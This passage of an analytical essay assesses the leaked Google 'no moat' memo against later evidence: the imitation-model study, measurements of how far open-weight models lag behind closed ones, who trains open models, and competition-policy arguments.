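Google's workforce is also so large that one gloomy memo hardly helps outsiders tell whether the company's position is secure or lost. On the day of the leak, The Next Platform pointed out that Google has thousands of researchers and tens of thousands of software engineers, all with their own opinions about AI. As an illustration with made-up rates, suppose there are 20,000 engineers and that, if Google's position were perfectly secure, only one in 10,000 would write a memo saying it was lost. We should still expect two such memos, and the chance of at least one is about 86%.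 If Google's position really were lost and one engineer in 1,000 wrote such a memo, the chance would be almost 100%.

Employees shared the memo thousands of times, according to Fortune, so it was arguably no ordinary memo. But if Sernau's opinion carries weight because he was an insider, Demis Hassabis's should too, and Hassabis disagreed with the memo's conclusions. He had a wider view of Google's AI work than Sernau did, and also more reason to defend it.

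Willison's view that the analysis stands on its own is a better reply, but it defends the argument by dropping the first premise. The argument then depends on whether Sernau was right, regardless of where he worked.

### An early test of cheap imitation

People who had helped inspire some of the memo's technical claims soon tested them. All seven makers of Koala, one of the chatbots Sernau used as evidence, wrote *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* with one other person (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). The paper appeared in May 2023, the month of the leak, and cites the memo as a sign of a growing belief that closed models would soon have no advantage. The memo is good evidence of that growing belief, whoever wrote it, though the paper's reference credits Patel and Ahmad and mentions no engineer.

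They studied imitation, which means fine-tuning a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. They count Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala as examples. In their experiments, they fine-tuned GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA. They used up to 150 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

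About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitation models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which. They rated roughly 70% of these answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The researchers write that the quality surprised them at first. Sernau had relied on this kind of evidence.

The models did much worse on tests with right and wrong answers. Training on broad ChatGPT conversations brought no improvement on exam questions, programming problems or factual questions, and sometimes lowered the scores. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, ChatGPT scored 31 and the LLaMA models scored as follows:

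| Model | Before fine-tuning | After training on broad ChatGPT conversations | After training on similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The last column shows that imitating ChatGPT cheaply can work for a narrow task. The researchers had ChatGPT produce about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs like those in the test, and training the larger LLaMA on them closed 7 of the 11 points between it and ChatGPT. But broad imitation, which a rival to ChatGPT would need, made both models worse at answering factual questions.

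The crowd workers missed this because the models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, the most heavily trained imitation 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Ratings by GPT-4, which LMSYS had used to judge Vicuna, showed the same trends as the human ratings. Sernau's claim that the best open models were "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT" was therefore probably true of their style but not of their knowledge.

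The study also bears on his central claim that many cheap improvements would make up for a small model's size. Adding more imitation data did little for accuracy, while starting from a larger model improved it steadily. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that companies with a lead in data, computing power or algorithms were best placed to keep an advantage, so in their view any moat lies in training the base model.

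In Sernau's defence, the researchers did not test everything he predicted. They used no model larger than 13 billion parameters and did not stack improvements by different contributors. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning or better ways of collecting data might have helped, and that ChatGPT may have seen some test questions during its own training. They also found that if two groups have equally good base models, one can easily copy the other's manner without paying for expensive training data. That is close to Sernau's view, but he thought LLaMA already gave outsiders a good enough base model.

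Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran old and new models on the leading benchmarks of each period in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published by the same newsletter as the memo. Across four benchmarks from 2023, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7, while Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 39.9. By their account, open models closed that gap only in July 2024, fifteen months after Sernau posted his memo, when Llama 3.1 scored 86. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, about 31 times as many as Vicuna. The study covered only a selection of models, so a smaller one may have closed the gap sooner.

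Sernau was right that small models would become very good. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by the research group Epoch AI, reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models within a year or less. Cloutier and colleagues cite Qwen2.5-72B, which came close to OpenAI's GPT-4o. But Qwen's developer trained it on 18 trillion tokens, the kind of large, expensive training run that Sernau expected to matter less.

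### How far behind open models are now

The third premise is a forecast, which can now be checked against more than three years of releases. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, had reached that score 93 days earlier, and its successor led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

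These figures depend on when the lag is measured. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and its lag has grown by a day each day since. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lag is longer.

Other estimates differ, partly because they measure different abilities. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, and Barry uses a cybersecurity version of it in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK AI Security Institute reports its own tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looks at the length of the tasks a model can complete.

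| Source | What it measures | How far open-weight models are behind |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
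| *How far behind are open models?*, 2026 | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The private benchmarks are especially important because developers can train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test. A three-month lag on a public index may therefore be somewhat longer in real use.

Even so, the gaps are small, and anyone who expected closed models to pull years ahead would have been wrong. But even a small gap matters when models are improving quickly. Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months is 0.8 of a doubling, so at any given time the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2 to the power of 0.8) as the best open models can.

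Customers have paid for that difference. Sernau predicted they would not pay for a restricted model if free ones were comparable, yet Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since May 2025. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for daily work. They thought this was partly because Anthropic had built better products around its model and partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work.

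Another explanation, from the newsletter Interconnects, is that the best closed models "keep unlocking even more valuable tasks" while open ones stay in "perpetual catch-up". If so, each closed model has only a brief advantage, as Sernau expected. A company can still make a great deal of money from brief advantages if it keeps producing them, and a few have done so since 2023.

It is less clear whether the gap is still closing. Cloutier and colleagues found that in each new era, open models match the first closed model in about half the time it took in the previous era. They took 8.5 months to match the first closed model that reasons at length before answering, and between 4.8 and 6 months to match the first that works as an agent. But a closed developer jumps ahead again at the start of each era. Raschka's figures show no steady decline in the lag. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came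 out in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Epoch AI's average lag was three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

Mozilla gives the most encouraging figure for Sernau's side. It estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, faster than for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla also says the gap "resets every release cycle", and a new closed release could easily invalidate that projection.

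### Who trains the open models

The memo's explanation for the closing gap has held up less well than its forecast. Sernau wrote that the barrier to training and experimentation had fallen to "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop." But companies develop the open-weight models that now come closest to the best closed ones. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) names Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu as developers of such models, and Amazon has now joined them. Raschka's catalogue lists Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters, whereas Sernau had urged Google to take models with fewer than 20 billion parameters more seriously.

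Moonshot is a partial exception. Interconnects described it as competing with Anthropic and OpenAI with "far, far fewer resources", so following the leaders seems much cheaper than leading. But the newsletter attributed Kimi K3 to Moonshot's skill at scaling up data, algorithms and other known ingredients. That work is very different from a hobbyist adding a $100 update to someone else's model.

*The AI Community Building the Future?* studied 348,181 models on Hugging Face and found that hobbyists are still active. Many individuals fine-tune models that companies have released. But more than 70% of the models had no downloads, 1% accounted for 99% of downloads, and a handful of companies had developed the widely used ones. About 89% of developers did not collaborate with anyone in the network the study mapped. Developers probably build on one another's work more than that figure suggests,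 because they can fine-tune someone else's model without contributing to its original page.

Whether open models keep up depends largely on whether companies keep paying for big training runs and giving away the weights. Sernau had little reason to consider this in April 2023, since the weights he was writing about had leaked.

### Whether open models make AI markets competitive

Vipra and Korinek's working paper explains why competition authorities might still have plenty to do even if open models stay only a few months behind. Training a leading model is expensive, while each extra answer costs little, so the average cost of an answer falls as a company sells more of them. If F is the cost of training, q the number of answers and c the cost of running the model once, the average cost is F/q + c.

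Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate of more than $100 million for training GPT-4. If a company spends $100 million on training and two cents on running each answer, its average cost per answer is 12 cents when it sells a billion answers and 3 cents when it sells ten billion. The larger seller can charge prices at which the smaller one loses money. This is why they think the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company can serve it more cheaply than several.

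A company that downloads free model weights doesn't have to pay F. This is the best argument for the fourth premise, and Vipra and Korinek accept much of it. They expected intense competition behind the frontier and a smaller role for competition policy there. Mozilla reported in September 2026 that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price. Cloutier and colleagues say that one company, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. Customers who can make do with a slightly older model have real alternatives.

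There are far fewer providers at the frontier. Interconnects counts four substantial providers of closed models, and Cloutier and colleagues refer to an "OpenAI-Anthropic duopoly", though they think competition now extends beyond it. Vipra and Korinek predicted roughly this market in 2023, with a few leaders and many others behind them.

They describe the memo as claiming that Google and OpenAI faced no significant barriers to entry. That goes a little further than Sernau, whose sentence about the barrier to entry concerned training and experimentation. Someone can experiment with a model on a laptop without being able to sell one that competes with Google's. They also cite Gudibande and colleagues against Sernau's claim that small models could approach the abilities of large ones.

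But they take one "important insight" from the memo, that trade secrets may not be the most significant barrier to competition. Companies may instead dominate through vertical integration (controlling several stages of production) or by "owning their ecosystem". Microsoft, for example, was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and charged $30 per user per month for AI features in its office software. A rival with an equally good model would still have needed computing power and a way to reach those customers.

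A company can give a model away to attract developers to its technology, then earn money from related services such as hosting. In the memo, Sernau recommended something similar, citing Chrome and Android as examples for Google to follow. Android is open source, yet in 2018 the European Commission fined Google more than €4 billion for using it to protect its search engine. The memo is therefore poor evidence that open models leave regulators little to do.

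Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), happened to begin its work on the subject the day the memo leaked, with *AI Foundation Models* (2023). Open models improved a good deal over the following year, but the regulator became more worried. "When we started this work, we were curious," the CMA's chief executive said in April 2024. "Now, we have real concerns." The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reports that the CMA still considered open models an important force for competition.

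*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues for acting before the largest companies extend their power further. Its goals include more competition among providers of computing power and open channels for distributing AI, but free model weights don't secure either one.

A warning from Vipra and Korinek supports restraint in regulation better than the memo does. They say compliance has large fixed costs, which big companies can bear more easily than new ones, so a badly designed rule could strengthen the companies it was meant to control. This would be true even if Google and OpenAI had very deep moats.

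Governments may also want to intervene for reasons unrelated to competition. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban could have removed some of the competition assumed in the fourth premise.
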